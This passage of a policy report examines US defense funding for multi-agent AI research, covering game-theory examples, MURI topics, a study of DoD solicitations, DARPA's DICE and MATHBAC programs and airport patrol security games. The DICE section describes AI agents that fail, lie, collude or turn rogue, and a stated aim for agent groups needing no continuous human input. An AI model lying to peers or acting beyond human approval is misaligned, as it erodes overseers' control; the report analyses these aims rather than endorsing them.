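The two-owner game shows why the choice of standard matters. Suppose a device that both owners trust tosses a coin and sends both robots North or both South. This is a correlated equilibrium, because a robot that disobeyed would miss the other and gain nothing. Each owner averages 2, compared with 0.75 in the game's third Nash equilibrium, where the robots choose independently at random.

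Agents can reach something similar without the device by reducing their regret. An agent's regret is the difference between what it earned and what the best single choice, repeated every round, would have earned against the same moves by the others. If every agent's average regret falls to zero, the group's pattern of play approaches a weaker form of correlated equilibrium, even if no agent knows the others' payoffs.

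As a sign that progress was possible, the topic chiefs pointed to generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN consists of two neural networks, one of which produces fake data while the other tries to distinguish it from real data. Training often fails, and a game with one number per player shows how. Player 1 chooses *x* to make the product *xy* small, and Player 2 chooses *y* to make it large. The equilibrium is *x* = *y* = 0. Suppose each player repeatedly takes a small step, of size η, in the direction that helps it:

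*x* → *x* − η*y*  and  *y* → *y* + η*x*

The squared distance from the equilibrium, *x*² + *y*², grows by a factor of 1 + η² with every step, so the players spiral outward. The extragradient method, which dates from the 1970s, corrects this. Each player works out where both would be after an ordinary step, then moves from the original position in the direction that would be best at the predicted one. The factor becomes 1 − η² + η⁴, which is less than 1 for any η between 0 and 1, so the players spiral inward. If η is 0.1, the squared distance grows by 1 percent a step under the ordinary rule and shrinks by about 1 percent under the extragradient method. ONR wanted guarantees like this for games with many players, hidden information and payoffs that change over time.

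The topic chiefs listed these uses: "conflicts, cyber defense, network interdiction and defense, economic markets, and more". (Interdiction means cutting an opponent's supply or communication lines.) The tests they suggested were much less military and included driving in simulated cities and certain sports. Apart from the list of uses, a civilian agency could have published the same page.

### The two winning teams

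ONR made two awards on this topic, to teams with quite different approaches. Christos Papadimitriou of Columbia University, who led one team, studies how hard it is to compute solutions to games. Vijay Subramanian of the University of Michigan, who led the other, works on control and games in which agents have different information.

Papadimitriou had worked on the second question long before ONR asked it. In *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium* (2006), Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved that finding a Nash equilibrium is as hard as any problem in a class called PPAD. Computer scientists generally believe that the hardest problems in this class have no efficient solution. A correlated equilibrium is easier to find, because linear programming can compute one when the payoffs are written out in full. In *An Impossibility Theorem in Game Dynamics* (2023), Milionis, Papadimitriou,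 Piliouras and Spendlove showed that in some games, no fixed rule for updating the players' strategies leads to a Nash equilibrium from every starting point. An early version appeared in 2022, a year before the ONR announcement.

Papadimitriou's later papers develop an alternative, the sink equilibrium. In a payoff table, an arrow runs from one cell to another if a single player could make that move by changing its own choice and would prefer the result. A sink equilibrium is a set of cells in which the arrows lead from any cell to any other and none lead out. The two-owner game has two sink equilibria, one for each meeting point. In the guard-and-intruder game, the arrows run in a circle through all four cells, so the whole table is a single sink equilibrium.

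In *Swim till You Sink* (2024), Hakim, Milionis, Papadimitriou and Piliouras studied how likely a natural learning process is to end up in each sink equilibrium. They found an efficient way to calculate this when play starts from a known cell, and used simulations for other starting points. In the two-owner game, each meeting point has a probability of one half if the starting cell is random, because the game is symmetric. *Sink Equilibria and the Attractors of Learning in Games* (Biggar and Papadimitriou, 2025) disproved a conjecture that sink equilibria match the long-run outcomes of a standard learning rule one to one.

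Subramanian's work bears more on the first question. In a long game, the history an agent must consider grows every round. With two possible observations per round, there are over a million possible histories after 20 rounds. Kao and Subramanian (2022) studied how team members can compress these histories. In *Information Compression in Dynamic Games* (2024), Tang, Subramanian and Teneketzis extended the idea to agents with different interests. They defined one kind of summary that always allows an equilibrium in which every agent relies on it. A stricter kind also preserves every equilibrium payoff the agents could reach using their full histories, under two common definitions of equilibrium.

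These papers address parts of ONR's request, including the existence of solutions, alternatives to Nash equilibrium and the outcomes of learning, but they do not try to infer unknown goals from behavior, and none includes a test that resembles city driving or sports. The 2024 papers by both groups appeared in the summer, within a few months of the grants' planned start on May 1, so the money can hardly have prompted them. Both lines of research also began before the announcement. ONR asked for work that the two team leaders were already doing, so selection explains their record better than steering does.

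The same may not be true of everyone the topic reached. A MURI team includes other professors and their students, some of whom may have moved toward multi-agent problems because the money was there. In fiscal 2026, 431 white papers did not lead to an award, and the group behind each one had spent time fitting its ideas to a defense topic. Some of these groups presumably relabeled existing plans, while others may have developed new ones and pursued them with different funding. A list of winners gives no information about the other team members or the unsuccessful applicants, although steering may be most common among researchers who had to stretch their ideas to fit the topic.

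### The mean-field games award of 2018

In 2018, AFOSR supported a different approach to large groups with a MURI award for research on mean-field games. The award went to a team at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) that included Wilfrid Gangbo and Stanley Osher. Two groups of mathematicians had independently introduced these games in 2006. Mean-field games replace a very large number of similar agents with a smooth crowd. Each agent responds to the density of the crowd instead of to every other agent, and is too small to affect that density by itself.

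Suppose each agent wants to cross a square while saving energy and avoiding congestion. Let ρ(*x*, *t*) be the density of the crowd at position *x* and time *t*, and let *F*(*x*, ρ) be the cost of being there. Let φ(*x*, *t*) be the lowest total cost that an agent at that position can expect from then on. If moving at speed *v* costs ½*v*² per second, two equations describe the game:

−∂φ/∂*t* + ½|∇φ|² = *F*(*x*, ρ)

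∂ρ/∂*t* = ∇ · (ρ∇φ)

The upper equation gives each agent's best plan for a given crowd, which is to move in the direction that reduces φ fastest. It is related to the equation Isaacs used for pursuit at RAND, but without an opponent. The lower equation describes how the crowd moves when every agent follows that plan. A solution must satisfy both equations, so that the crowd each agent expects is the one that forms. Neither equation includes the number of agents, so a million agents are no harder to handle than a thousand.

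The difficulty is the number of variables that describe each agent. On a grid with 10 points per variable, an agent with six variables requires a million points, and one with 100 variables requires 10^100, far too many for any computer. Ruthotto, Osher and colleagues (2020), who acknowledged the MURI award, used neural networks to avoid the grid and solved examples with 100 variables on an ordinary workstation. They worked with a special class of mean-field games in which the agents are self-interested, but researchers can find the solution by minimizing a single overall cost, much as they would for a team.

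A military funder could use such methods to plan the movement of a large swarm. The same equations also describe pedestrians and financial traders, and the researchers' test problems included crowds that avoid obstacles. As with the 2024 topic, the winners were already experts. Osher had worked on equations like the upper one since the 1980s, and Gangbo had worked since the 1990s on optimal transport, the mathematics of moving a distribution from one shape to another as efficiently as possible. The subject they applied these skills to was already 12 years old at the time of the award, so the award is better evidence that MURI can enlarge a line of research than that it can start one.

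### Multi-agent topics from fiscal 2023 to 2026

Two awards are too few to show what kinds of game MURI favors. The program's announcements give a larger sample, with 97 topics over four fiscal years. They listed 24 topics for fiscal 2023 (Department of Defense, 2022), 25 for fiscal 2024, 26 for fiscal 2025 (Department of Defense, 2024), and 22 for fiscal 2026.

The classification in the table below is this report's own. A topic is "central" if its main subject is how several artificial decision-makers act or learn in a shared environment, and "partial" if this is one element of a broader subject. The framing is "mixed-motive" if the agents' goals in the text can partly conflict, "team" if they share a goal, "zero-sum" if one side gains whatever the other loses, and "none" if the text does not indicate how their goals are related. The classification is based only on titles for all fiscal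 2023 topics and for later topics that are plainly about other sciences.

| Fiscal year | Topic | Role of multi-agent AI | Framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | No title qualifies | – | – |
| 2024 | Theory and Algorithms for Learning and Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems (ONR) | Central | Mixed-motive |
| 2025 | Safety of Intelligent Autonomous Systems under Dynamic Conditions (ONR) | Partial: people and machines with incomplete information and different beliefs | None |
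| 2026 | Ethical Constructs and Adaptive Learning Systems (AFOSR) | Partial: how people and machines interpret one another's ethical behavior | Team |
| 2026 | Ontology Engineering for Machine Learning in Open-ended Sensor, Model, User Systems (ARO) | Partial: devices that share data and models | Team |
| 2026 | Evaluation and Monitoring of Large-Scale Generative AI (ONR) | Partial: groups of people and AI agents that evaluate other AI | Team |

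Only one of the 97 topics is centrally about multi-agent AI, and it concerns mixed-motive games. This counts in the department's favor, because a funder that wanted only research on combat would be unlikely to ask for games that "may not be zero-sum". But one topic is not enough to show a policy, and the count may be too low. For example, a 2023 topic titled "Neuro-Inspired Distributed Deep Learning" could cover interacting learners. The table also leaves out DARPA programs, as well as grants to single investigators, which follow a different process.

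Some of these topics have opponents but no game. In the 2025 safety topic, ONR wanted systems to keep their safety margins in "adversarial conditions", and in the 2026 ethics topic, AFOSR described the department's environments as adversarial. Both topics place cooperating agents in a hostile environment. A researcher can study the cooperation as a team game and treat the enemy as a disturbance, like bad weather. This approach leaves out third parties with their own interests, such as allies or civilian operators. The three team topics from 2026 leave them out too, and only the 2024 topic includes them.

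### Patterns in 16 years of solicitations

The most thorough study of older calls, by Widder and colleagues, has a much broader scope. They arrived at their 7,187 documents from 2007 to 2023 by downloading 46,175 solicitations from the government's grants website, keeping the 9,292 from the DoD and discarding those that were not PDF files. To explore the documents, they used a searchable database and grouped nearly identical titles to identify programs that recur from year to year. They also used a topic model, a statistical method that sorts passages by the words that tend to occur together, for which they chose 40 themes.

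Widder and colleagues used the tools to decide what to read and based their conclusions on the reading. They concentrated on three recurring programs: MURI, the Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship and the Minerva Research Initiative, which funds social science. They also read DARPA calls that mention AI and battlefield uses.

In the three recurring programs, they found a pattern they call "one small problem". The writer of a call praises a method, then points out that it does not yet work under realistic conditions, to make the case for more research. In a 2011 MURI call on game theory, the writers observed that the theory describes "emotionless geniuses" instead of ordinary people, and asked for ways to model deception. In a 2015 call, the objection was that game theory assumes a stable environment. In a 2021 call, the writers praised reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial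 and error, for its "dramatic success" at games like chess and Go, but questioned whether it would work on practical problems.

ONR's 2024 topic has this form, with praise for Go followed by a list of real-world complications. Widder and colleagues argue that the pattern presents a method as a good investment and directs further work on it toward military conditions. The 2011 call supports their argument, since deception is an obvious military interest but only one of many ways in which people differ from the players in game theory. The 2024 topic is a weaker example, because hidden information, changing environments and mixed motives are also standard problems for academics who study traffic or markets.

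The pattern may also be less distinctive than it appears. Most requests for research money, from any funder, describe a promising method and something it cannot yet do, because otherwise there would be nothing to fund. A study would need to compare military calls with those from a civilian agency to show that they use the pattern differently, and Widder and colleagues did not make that comparison. They also did not measure how often the pattern occurs, and they present their analysis as "indicative" rather than as a survey of all the documents. They read calls, not awards or results, and suggest studying the resulting contracts next. Studies that compare researchers with and without defense money can show more directly whether the money changed their plans.

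Some of their evidence supports the opposite view, that the calls follow academic fashion. They report that new techniques appeared in calls shortly after becoming prominent among academics. Control theory, the mathematics of steering a system toward a desired state, was a common theme in MURI calls in the late 2000s. Network science and "big data" replaced it around 2012, and AI later became the dominant theme. Revisions of a 2013 Minerva call also changed "belief formation" to "belief propagation", the name of a popular algorithm at the time.

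They give a 2024 call that "focuses entirely on generative adversarial networks" as another example. If this is ONR's multi-agent topic, the description is too strong, because GANs appear there only as background, not in the objective or the four research questions. But the background does show the influence of academic research. GANs date from 2014, and by 2023 their training problems had led to a large theoretical literature. The topic chiefs used that literature to argue that researchers could now take on harder games.

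These two views are compatible if calls take their methods from academics and their problems from the department. For example, a program officer can borrow reinforcement learning from the universities and ask for a version that works against a deceptive opponent. For research on multi-agent AI, the choice of problem matters more than the choice of method because it includes the framing. A researcher can study the two-owner game with old or new algorithms, but a call for work on deception gives little reason to study it at all.

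Deep learning is the clearest exception to the idea that the department follows fashion. It had transformed computer vision by the mid-2010s, but in solicitations from 2017 and 2018 the department still complained of its "crippling fragility" and need for large amounts of data. Several calls excluded deep learning approaches altogether. The department became more accepting around 2020. In a MURI topic from that year, it cited the success of self-driving cars as evidence for machine learning, while warning that tiny changes in conditions could easily defeat it. Widder and colleagues consider this acceptance poorly justified, because the problems the department had identified remained and self-driving cars were still in limited trials.

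For several years, some program officers tried to direct researchers away from deep learning, the most popular method in AI. They had good technical reasons, and the research they funded instead may have been valuable. But the field kept moving toward deep learning, with a great deal of money from technology companies, and the department changed its position. A funder has much less power to discourage a method when researchers can easily get funding for it elsewhere.

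## How DARPA programs turn a military aim into technical targets

A professor with a MURI grant has up to five years to work on a defense agency's topic and no set test to pass. DARPA manages research more closely and can drop teams partway through a program. In 2026 it requested proposals for two programs on groups of AI agents, DICE and MATHBAC. Their documents show how officials turned a military aim into specific technical problems.

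### The DARPA model

A DARPA program usually starts as the idea of one program manager, whom the agency recruits from a university, a company or elsewhere in government. According to DARPA's *What is a Program Manager?*, managers serve for two years, which can be extended to four. DARPA's *Program Managers* explains that they set a program's challenges and milestones and lead the work.

Every DARPA program begins with answers to eight questions, the Heilmeier Catechism, which help the agency decide whether the risk is worth taking (DARPA's *Structured for innovation*). George Heilmeier, who ran DARPA in the mid-1970s, asked, among other things, who would care if an idea worked and what "exams" would show progress midway and at the end. A program manager therefore has to think of a test before any researcher applies, which favors ideas that can show measurable progress within a few years.

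The programs are temporary too. In 2016, about 100 managers ran roughly 250 programs, which lasted three to five years on average, according to DARPA's *Our Research*. When a program ended, the agency moved its resources to other priorities. A service research office can support work for longer. ONR, for example, supported Tucker's group at Princeton for 24 years. Isaacs's theory of pursuit took more than a decade to reach a published book, so it would have been a poor fit for a DARPA program.

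Most programs have several phases, each with its own metrics for DARPA to measure. The agency may continue with only some of the teams after a phase, so it can influence the research long after the first award. It also stays in contact with teams between tests. DICE teams, for example, must submit quarterly reports and meet with DARPA every two weeks.

### From "contested environments" to a design without a center

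On its web page for Decentralized Artificial Intelligence through Controlled Emergence (*DICE*), DARPA predicts that future conflicts will "unfold at machine speed". The agency wants groups of AI agents that can carry out long missions in "contested environments" while remaining under human control. An opponent there may jam radios, destroy equipment and spread false information.

DARPA's call for proposals, *Decentralized Artificial Intelligence through Controlled Emergence (DICE)* (2026), turns this military condition into an objection to how developers now build multi-agent systems. Most systems have an orchestrator, a central program or agent that assigns tasks and collects results. DARPA accepts that this design may work well for predictable office tasks, but expects it to fail in a conflict. The table summarizes the argument.

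| Condition | Problem for an orchestrator | What DARPA wants |
|---|---|---|
| An opponent can disable or take over any machine | Losing the orchestrator stops the mission, and a captured one can mislead every agent | No fixed central coordinator |
| Some agents fail, lie or develop goals of their own | One agent's false report can spread through the whole group | A group that can isolate bad agents and carry on |
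| Communication is slow or unreliable | News must reach the orchestrator, and a new plan must come back, before the agents can adapt | Direct contact between agents, with few messages |

Part of the argument also applies outside the military. A language model that orchestrates other agents can consider only a limited amount of text, so it becomes a bottleneck as the group grows. A company with thousands of agents would have the same problem.

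A contested environment also doesn't strictly require decentralization. A spare orchestrator would remove the single point of failure, although it wouldn't shorten the delays. DARPA allows some such designs, in which agents elect temporary leaders and form hierarchies, as long as the group can replace them quickly and no fixed authority is necessary. But in *Decentralized Artificial Intelligence through Controlled Emergence (DICE) Questions and Answers (Q&As)*, its answers to applicants, DARPA ruled out any method that needs a central, up-to-date map of which agents can reach one another.

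The same teams must also develop ways to keep each individual agent to its assigned role during a long mission.

### Scale, messages and compromised agents

DICE will last 36 months. The targets below come from *Decentralized Artificial Intelligence through Controlled Emergence (DICE)* (2026), a briefing for applicants by program manager Susmit Jha. DARPA calls the targets "notional" and expects to refine them.

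| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | Decentralization | Robustness to attack | Scale |
| Length | 9 months | 15 months | 12 months |
| Agents | 500 | 5,000 | 100,000 |
| Messages in a whole mission | 5,000 | 50,000 | 1 million |
| Failed or compromised agents | 20%, ordinary failures | 20%, possibly malicious | 33% |
| Messages needed to recover from a disruption | O(n²) | O(n log n) | O(n) |

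The last row limits how fast the number of messages may grow with the number of agents, *n*. O(n²), for instance, means the number of messages grows no faster than some fixed multiple of *n*². The limits below assume that multiple is 1 and the logarithm is to base 2, with the figure for each phase in bold.

| Limit | 500 agents | 5,000 agents | 100,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| n² | **250,000** | 25 million | 10 billion |
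| n log n | 4,500 | **61,000** | 1.7 million |
| n | 500 | 5,000 | **100,000** |

Each agent can therefore send about 500 messages per recovery in Phase 1, 12 in Phase 2 and one in Phase 3. In Phase 1, every agent can contact every other. In Phase 2, agents have to pass news along. If each agent that has the news sends it to one new agent per round, the number that have it doubles each time, and 13 rounds are enough to reach 5,000 agents. The Phase 3 limit is about the minimum if every agent has to get the news. A method can use fewer messages only if most of the group doesn't need it.

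The Phase 1 limit is very loose. The mission sizes come to ten messages per agent in every phase, so a Phase 1 recovery could take 50 times as many messages as the mission, while a Phase 3 recovery could take only a tenth as many. The Phase 1 targets don't contradict each other, because the mission sizes are minimums that a system must be able to handle.

These limits are also easier to meet than they look. A method that always used 100 messages per agent would satisfy O(n), yet it would send 10 million messages in a group of 100,000 agents. Because the limits describe growth, the test team would need to run a method at several group sizes to check whether it complies.

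The targets for compromised agents are much more demanding. Computer scientists call an agent Byzantine if it may do anything at all, including telling different agents different things. Suppose drone A tells drone B to go north, but drone C tells B that A ordered south. B can't tell whether A gave two different orders or C is lying. With a fourth drone, B can follow the majority. In 1980, Marshall Pease, Robert Shostak and Leslie Lamport proved that, without unforgeable signatures on their messages, *n* agents can be sure of agreeing despite *f* liars only if *n* is greater than 3*f*. A group of 100,000 can therefore tolerate at most 33,333 liars. If all of the 33 percent in Phase 3 may lie, DARPA's target is just below this maximum.

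Together, this target and the message limit rule out solutions that guarantee agreement without using randomness. Danny Dolev and Rüdiger Reischuk proved in 1985 that such solutions can require a number of messages that grows with the square of the number of liars. For 33,000 liars, that means hundreds of millions of messages, while the Phase 3 limit allows about 100,000. Researchers will have to use randomness, settle for agreement that is only probable or approximate, or find ways for agents to act safely without agreeing. DARPA leaves the choice of method to the teams, but its targets favor one kind of theory, and it has told applicants to expect "statistical guarantees, not strict determinism".

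### An auction without an auctioneer

DARPA uses an auction to illustrate how a group might divide up a mission. Suppose someone asks the nearest agent to get supplies to a town that a flood has cut off. An agent that receives the request has three options:

- **Pass it on.** A weather sensor has no useful skill, so it forwards the mission to its neighbors.
- **Bid for a part.** A drone offers to photograph the roads at a cost of 2 units of battery, and announces that someone still has to clear a road and drive the supplies in. A bulldozer then bids to clear the road.
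- **Take everything that is left.** Only the delivery now remains, and a truck volunteers for it.

If another drone bids 3 units to take the photographs, the agents can agree on the lower bid. If the first drone later crashes, they only need to auction the photography again. This local repair can use far fewer messages than making a new plan for everyone. In the Contract Net of 1980, the node that announced a task also chose the winner, whereas here the group has to agree on one.

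Agents that bid prices for jobs have a reason to misreport their costs. A standard remedy from mechanism design, the branch of game theory about designing rules, is to give the job to the lowest bidder but pay it the second-lowest bid. Suppose two drones have costs of 2 and 3. If both bid their true costs, the first wins, receives 3 and gains 1. It can't increase its payment by bidding lower, and if it bids above 3 it loses a profitable job. The second could win only by bidding below 2, and would then receive 2 for work that costs it 3. Each drone does best by bidding its true cost, whatever the other does.

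Payments influence agents that want them, but a drone under an opponent's control can bid zero, win a photography task and never take the photographs. The group therefore also needs to track which agents keep their promises, and DARPA asks for a reputation system with no central record-keeper. Compromised agents can attack that system too, by vouching for one another. DICE thus combines mechanism design, which usually assumes that agents are self-interested, with Byzantine fault tolerance, which deals with arbitrary misbehavior.

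DARPA presents a simple auction only as an example, and warns that it would take several rounds of messages. The agency also suggests reinforcement learning, elected leaders and population games. Population games describe very large groups of agents, as do the mean-field games that AFOSR funded.

Many of these ideas come from recent academic work. Jha cites a 2024 study by Piatti and colleagues as evidence that cooperation can emerge among AI agents that share a common resource. This is a mixed-motive problem because each agent has an incentive to take more than its share. Jha then objects that such methods have been tried only on simple missions. This objection fits the "one small problem" pattern that Widder and colleagues found in MURI calls.

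### The tests, from a common baseline to playoffs

A separate test team, which cannot compete, will build the simulator, the agents and the missions. In month 8, the test team will compare the competing teams' methods with the best centrally orchestrated system it can assemble. The competing teams will receive that baseline in month 6, and the test team may keep improving it until the final comparison. This prevents the competing teams from choosing a weak baseline.

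From Phase 2, the teams' agents will play against one another, with rounds in months 13, 16 and 19. DARPA will use another playoff in month 23 to decide which teams stay, and expects to keep more than one. Phase 3 includes a public leaderboard in month 30 and a closed final in month 35, with missions the competitors have not seen. If the program starts on February 1, 2027, the date DARPA gave for budgeting, the month 23 playoff will take place in December 2028.

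DARPA requires a centralized baseline only in Phase 1. The program could therefore end with a very good decentralized system for 100,000 agents but no direct evidence that it beats a centralized one at that size. DARPA's argument for decentralization is strongest at that scale. The month 8 result will also come from a mission chosen to suit decentralization, and DARPA expects orchestration to be better for some missions with fixed workflows.

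The playoffs may not be zero-sum. DARPA asked applicants for the testing role to describe the "conflicting and orthogonal goals" of opposing teams, and orthogonal, or unrelated, goals leave room for both sides to succeed. When an applicant asked whether the contests would be zero-sum, DARPA only referred them back to the call for proposals. Whatever the missions look like, the scoring could determine the answer, because competition for a limited number of places can turn a mixed-motive game into something close to a zero-sum one. Suppose Red and Blue both need a bridge. They score 10 each if they take turns, but if Red blocks the bridge, Red scores 6 and Blue 3. Red should take turns if DARPA judges teams by total score, but block the bridge if it judges them by rank.

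DARPA gives planning for an entire conflict as an example of a mission. Agents would acquire raw materials, run factories, maintain supply lines, deploy units, fight and assess the damage. Some would negotiate for materials or ask others to defend a mine. Each fighting unit could be a language model, but the simulator could decide battles by simple probabilities instead of detailed physics. The test team will simulate a captured or rogue agent by instructing an agent to behave like one. That makes the tests easier to run, but they may not cover an attacker who studies a method to find its weak points.

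DARPA expects the test team to release the simulator publicly so that other AI researchers can use it. Some Phase 3 missions will stay private because they contain restricted government information. DARPA also expects teams to publish most of their research, although some awards will require teams to get its permission first.

### MATHBAC

DARPA's call for proposals, *Mathematics of Boosting Agentic Communication (MATHBAC)* (2026), concerns agents that cooperate on scientific problems. The agency complains that developers arrange communication between agents by trial and error. It wants a theory of how many agents a task needs, what kinds, and which should talk to which at each stage. It also wants to know what the agents should tell one another, so a separate group of teams will search large amounts of data for general principles that agents could then share as common knowledge.

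One suggested approach treats each agent as a mathematical operator, a rule that turns an input into an output. Two simple agents show why this might help. The Simulator is slow but accurate, and computes *y* = 10*x*. The Guesser is fast but uses an incorrect rule, *y* = 9*x*. Their task is to find the *x* that gives *y* = 100. The Guesser proposes 100 ÷ 9, or about 11.1. The Simulator computes the result as 111.1, which is 11.1 too high, so the Guesser subtracts 11.1 ÷ 9 and proposes about 9.88. Each exchange reduces the error to a ninth of its previous size, and seven exchanges reduce it to less than a millionth of its original size.

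If the Guesser believed that *y* = 4*x*, each correction would overshoot and increase the error by half. The conversation succeeds only if the Guesser's multiplier is above 5. Researchers could work this out without running the agents. Numerical analysts have long used approximations that take little computation to speed up accurate calculations in this way. Language models follow no such simple rule, so DARPA wants teams to build simplified models that predict how each agent will respond.

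DARPA plans to run MATHBAC for 34 months. Phase I lasts 16 months and uses agents that don't learn or change. DARPA will pay at most $2 million per award in this phase, or $125,000 a month, the same rate as a typical MURI award in 2026. In the 18 months of Phase II, teams will combine both lines of work and let the agents change themselves and their ways of communicating. DARPA will decide which teams continue based on Phase I results, new proposals and available money.

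An independent team will measure how often the agents succeed under each method of arranging communication, how quickly they finish, and whether the method works on related tasks. From month 8, the standard is a "living metric": the best AI system for scientific discovery available at the time. This keeps the comparison current, but a team could fall behind because a company released a better model, even if the team's theory of communication was sound. In Phase II, the agents must significantly outperform human experts who have the best AI models and hand-designed communication rules.

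Teams looking for principles must instead rediscover a known law, using agents trained only on literature from before its discovery, and then find a new one. DARPA's example of a very ambitious goal is to rediscover the periodic table and then find an equivalent for molecules.

Teams must explain mathematically why a method worked or failed. In its answers to applicants, DARPA (2026) said that a proposal offering better performance without new theory would not fit the program. This requirement helps protect foundational work, because a team that fails but can explain the failure has still produced something DARPA wants.

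Researchers elsewhere are already working on similar questions:

- **How to organize a team.** Lattimer, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *The New Science of Managing Agents*, tested one language model on 23 hard mathematics problems. Independent agents solved 35 percent, a team of four solved 57 percent, and a team that worked in phases solved 78 percent.
- **Whether to communicate.** Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, let agents share their work in a common folder. On a benchmark of unfamiliar problems, a communicating team did as well as four times as many independent agents. Independent agents could do better when computing power was limited or progress was hard to measure.
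- **Who should talk to whom.** Bateni, Hadizadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Networks for Agentic Information Aggregation*, studied agents that each see one piece of data and pass on only a prediction. If each agent hears from just one other, no chain of finite length can guarantee the best overall linear prediction for every set of three or more variables. If each hears from two, a well-designed network can.

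The theorem by Bateni and colleagues is closest to MATHBAC's goal because it identifies the number of connections at which an impossible task becomes possible. All three studies appeared between September and December 2026. DARPA does not appear to have announced any awards for MATHBAC or DICE by early December, although it had expected MATHBAC to start on September 15. MATHBAC is therefore joining an active field, and its clearest chance to change that field is its requirement for mathematical explanations.

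### Comparing the two programs

| | DICE | MATHBAC |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent | Failed, captured or rogue agents, and rival teams from Phase 2 | None |
| Setting | Simulated missions relevant to the military | Scientific problems |
| Test | A centralized system, then playoffs | The best current AI system, then human experts |
| Measure of success | Completed missions, number of agents, speed of recovery | Success rate, speed, generality and new principles, with a mathematical explanation |
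| Who continues | Teams chosen through playoffs | Teams chosen on results and a new proposal |

The military aim shapes DICE much more than it shapes MATHBAC. In DICE, it affects what can go wrong in a mission, what the agents do and how DARPA chooses the teams that stay. MATHBAC also has a military purpose, which DARPA's *MATHBAC* describes as transforming "scientific discovery for defense", but none of its tests are military. DARPA limited the program to science because scientific fields have large, organized bodies of knowledge and clear ways to check an answer. It also noted that discoveries often depend on combining disciplines and reasoning by analogy.

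The difference matters most for theorists. DICE teams also have to explain when and why decentralization helps, but a team with a deep theorem and slow software could lose in the playoffs. The same team has a better chance in MATHBAC if its theorem applies to communication between cooperating agents. Neither program is likely to suit a theorist who needs six years to finish a proof.

### What each program leaves room for

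DICE gives researchers considerable freedom within its subject. They can study negotiation, reputation, collusion, social norms and the spread of false information, and use methods from economics, control theory or biology. The program excludes experiments with physical robots and missions that are only about cybersecurity. When an applicant asked about coordinating parts of a small electricity grid, DARPA replied that the application had to be relevant to the department. The agency also wants a group of agents that needs no continuous human input after it receives its mission. Research into when agents should stop and ask for approval would work against that goal.

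MATHBAC applicants can choose any scientific field, but DARPA explained that specialists in cybersecurity or logistics can't simply apply existing AI to their own problems, because the program is for new mathematics. Research on human subjects is also excluded, which rules out experiments on how people and agents communicate. MATHBAC agents share a goal, so applicants have little reason to study lying or bargaining. DARPA mentions a Facebook experiment in which chatbots learned to negotiate over how to divide items, but only as an example of machines developing a new language.

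Neither program directly addresses the case of the two robots with different owners. DICE agents may come from several companies, but they all serve one commander's mission. Within a group, the agents share a goal, except for any saboteurs. Rival groups could have partly compatible goals, which would allow research on truces or sharing, but the playoffs may give teams little reason to do that research. A MATHBAC researcher could in principle study agents from competing laboratories that want to share data without losing credit, but none of the program's measures would reward that choice.

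### DICE and disaster response

DARPA names disaster response, scientific discovery and complex engineering as other problems that need decentralized teams. Jha opened the briefing with photographs of relief work after the 2010 Haiti earthquake and of the 2025 Palisades Fire in Los Angeles, beside an AI-generated image of a battlefield. The comparison is reasonable because after an earthquake, phone networks fail, reports conflict, and the office that should coordinate the response may be damaged. Local auctions could let drones, trucks and repair crews reassign tasks without waiting for that office.

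A rescue service would probably not need DICE's full protection against sources that send false reports. If up to *f* sources may fail silently, a drone needs *f* + 1 of them to be sure of getting one report. If up to *f* may send false reports, it needs 2*f* + 1 so that true reports outnumber false ones. With two bad sources, it needs five sources instead of three. False reports do occur in disasters, but a service that expects few of them could send far fewer messages by using a simpler method.

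Machines with different owners pose a harder problem. The fire department, the power company and a charity may all send machines to the same town, each with its own priorities. An auction can divide the work once they agree on a mission and on who pays, but DICE assumes that someone has already settled both. Once the simulator is public, researchers with other funding could add an earthquake scenario in which the machines have several owners and test whether the program's methods still work.

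## Games against an opponent

DICE is one of many defense-funded projects that pit AI agents against an opponent. Much of the mathematics behind these projects comes from two older lines of research, on guarding many places with too few guards and on poker. DARPA's air combat programs have taken AI agents from simulated dogfights to real fighter jets.

### Random patrols

In the 2000s, Milind Tambe of the University of Southern California (USC) and colleagues began developing security games. In these games, a defender commits to a random patrol, and an attacker observes it before choosing a target. An attacker who watches long enough can learn the odds, but not where the guard will be on a particular day.

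Suppose one guard protects two targets worth 4 and 1, and the attacker gains whatever the defender loses. If the guard covers the first target with probability *c*, the defender loses 4(1 − *c*) on average when that target is attacked. The average loss from an attack on the second target is *c*, because that target is open whenever the guard is at the first. The attacker will choose the target with the larger expected loss, so the defender should make the two losses equal. This gives *c* = 0.8 and an expected loss of 0.8. If the guard split time evenly between the targets, the attacker would choose the first and the expected loss would be 2. If the guard never left the first target, the attacker would choose the second and the defender would lose 1.

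In this zero-sum version, the guard does equally well whether or not the attacker can watch. Being watched can help the guard if the attacker has other aims. Suppose the attacker only wants publicity and values both targets equally, while the defender's losses are still 4 and 1. If the attacker cannot observe the patrols, the game's only equilibrium again costs the defender 0.8. If the attacker can observe them, the guard should cover the first target slightly more than half the time. The attacker then prefers the second target, and the defender's expected loss falls to about 0.5. A Stackelberg game is one in which one side commits first and the other responds.

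*Deployed ARMOR Protection* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2008) describes the first well-known use of the theory. Their ARMOR program began scheduling vehicle checkpoints at Los Angeles International Airport in August 2007 and dog patrols in November. The police had previously opened each checkpoint every other day, a pattern an attacker could easily learn. ARMOR instead drew each schedule at random, with odds that depended on the value of each target and the chance of catching someone there.

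The police did not know who might attack, so the researchers included several types of attacker, each with its own payoffs. This makes the calculation much harder. For the dog patrols, the police had 784 possible assignments, and each attacker had eight options: one of seven terminals, or no attack. The researchers' algorithm solved the game with four types of attacker in less than 80 seconds, whereas an older method could solve it with at most two types in 20 minutes.

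In the model, three dog teams on ARMOR's schedule did better than six teams that chose terminals with equal odds. But the program finds the best schedule for a given set of payoffs, so a comparison that uses the same payoffs is bound to favor it. Evidence from the airport is weaker. Police made several arrests at ARMOR's checkpoints, mostly of people carrying weapons in cars, but Pita and colleagues point out that this was not a controlled experiment. The officers liked the program, though they preferred schedules that left them some discretion.

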